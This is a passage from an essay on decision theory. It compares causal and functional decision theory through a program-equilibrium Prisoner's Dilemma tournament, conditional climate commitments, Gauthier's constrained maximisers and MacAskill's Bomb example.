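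Countries could play a submission game without computers by passing laws that depend on what other countries do. *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) analyses a general mechanism of this kind, and *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) applies it to climate treaties. The mechanism works much like the climate clique described earlier, in which countries make the largest cuts that their offers jointly allow. A country must never offer to do less when the others do more, and its offer can cover tariffs, technology transfers or vaccine donations as well as emissions cuts.

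Suppose two countries can each cut emissions by up to 10 units, and each unit lowers the payoff of the country that cuts it by 1 point and raises the other country's by 2. If they cut *x* and *y*, their payoffs are 2*y* − *x* and 2*x* − *y*. Without commitments, each does best to cut nothing. If each promises to match the other's cut up to 10 units, each cuts 10 and gains 10 points.

If they promise to match only up to 6 units, both cut 6 and gain 6. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither country can do better by changing only its own promise. Offering more has no effect, and offering less reduces both cuts. It is not a strong equilibrium, because both could gain by raising their limits together. Heitzig proves that, in a large class of games like this, the strong equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes in the core, which are those that no group of players could improve on for all its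 members by acting on its own. In the core outcomes of this example, at least one country cuts the full 10 units and the other cuts at least 5.

*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler 2026), a very preliminary paper, studies players who make conditional commitments repeatedly. It finds that players who keep switching to better commitments that others can't exploit eventually reach an efficient level of contributions.

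This works only if the laws are binding. When the time comes to cut emissions, each unit a country cuts still lowers its score by 1 point, so a government that was free to choose again would cut nothing. The CDT program is like such a government because it decides during the match.

### Good dispositions and irrational acts

A causal programmer who submits FairBot is submitting a program that will act irrationally by the standards of causal decision theory. When FairBot meets its copy, it cooperates, although defecting would score one point more against the same move. This doesn't trouble Schwarz, who describes it as standard lore that people are sometimes better off being irrational.

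MacAskill explains how this can be consistent by distinguishing a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, the criterion for winning is checkmate, but players choose moves using rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. He proposes applying causal decision theory to everything that has consequences, including acts, rules and characters, and calls this Global CDT. On this view, defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act, but it may be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what someone is like.

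He compares this with utilitarianism. People who learn that utilitarianism is true might start to seem like people who use others, and so do less good than before, but that would not make utilitarianism false. The comparison suits FairBot, which also responds to what it can determine about a program before the program acts.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that acts which express a rational disposition are themselves rational. He contrasted straightforward maximisers, who make the best reply in each situation, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, and argued that it can be rational to become a constrained maximiser. The CDT program is a straightforward maximiser, and FairBot is close to a constrained one. Schwarz notes that functional decision theory closely resembles Gauthier's proposal, which Yudkowsky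 and Soares didn't mention.

Gauthier's argument depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose that a share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and a straightforward maximiser deceives one of them with probability *q*. In all other cases both players defect. With the payoffs used here, the averages are:

- Constrained maximiser: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
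- Straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2*rq*

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*, where *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other, *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one, and *r* is the constrained share of the population. When half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than three times *q*. In a tournament with sound inference modules, *q* is 0, so constrained maximisers do better as long as they sometimes recognise each other. This makes such a tournament more favourable to them than most human situations.

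Schwarz accepts that such a disposition can be useful but not that it makes the act rational. He thinks someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once should obviously pay, even if people known to refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

He also suggests building a successful agent by keeping causal decision theory and changing what the agent wants. General goodwill isn't enough in the tournament. If an agent adds *w* times the other player's payoff to its own, cooperating is better whenever *w* is more than one half, whatever the other player does. The agent therefore either always defects or always cooperates, and if it always cooperates, a constant defector can exploit it.

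A more selective preference works better. If the CDT program values mutual cooperation at 4 points instead of 2, with its other payoffs unchanged, its best reply to cooperation is to cooperate, and its best reply to defection is still to defect. If it also looks first for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects by default, it makes the same moves as FairBot. So the same decision rule can earn FairBot's score with different preferences. Schwarz concedes that his well-meaning causal agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. He thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours, but one may well arise in orthonormal's tournament.

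### Acts, policies and programs

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a decision theory should evaluate. Causal decision theory evaluates acts, while functional decision theory, as *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents it, evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision function. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that decision theories are about which decisions are sensible, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. One critic replied that this settles the dispute by definition.

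The choice between these views matters a great deal in MacAskill's example Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb if a predictor, now long dead, predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote in a note that she predicted Right, so there is a bomb in Left.

Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of a terrible death, while a policy of taking Right always costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless the agent values avoiding that death at more than $10²⁶, so functional decision theory recommends taking Left even after the agent has read the note. MacAskill considers this enough to reject the theory, because he holds that an agent who knows exactly what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best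 outcome.

Abram Demski replied that a decision problem should include how agents come to face it, and that agents should be judged by how well they do over the whole process. MacAskill had objected to a similar standard using an example about sandwiches. Someone who expected to prefer avocado but has since found that they prefer hummus should not choose avocado because of their earlier expectation. Demski answered that a policy can respond to new information, so the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer. This answers the sandwich example, but it doesn't give someone who has already read the note any more reason to take the bomb.

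By Demski's standard, a tournament total is the right kind of evidence because it covers both a program's moves and how opponents respond to it. By MacAskill's standard, the total mixes how well the program chose with which moves it happened to face. The CDT program chose as well as it could in every match of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it scored less because FairBot and PrudentBot defected against it.

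*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) suggests that the two sides could answer different questions. Decision theory would determine which choices are rational, and commitment theory would determine which choices people should bind themselves to in advance, even if those choices are irrational when the time comes. Both sides already agree that anyone who can commit in advance to refusing blackmail should do so. The essay extends this to a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. It argues that this commitment covers situations nobody anticipated, while the dispositions that Global CDT recommends might not.

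The tournament's rules don't let a program rewrite its own code, so the CDT program can't make this commitment once it has entered. Its programmer can make it beforehand by submitting a different program.
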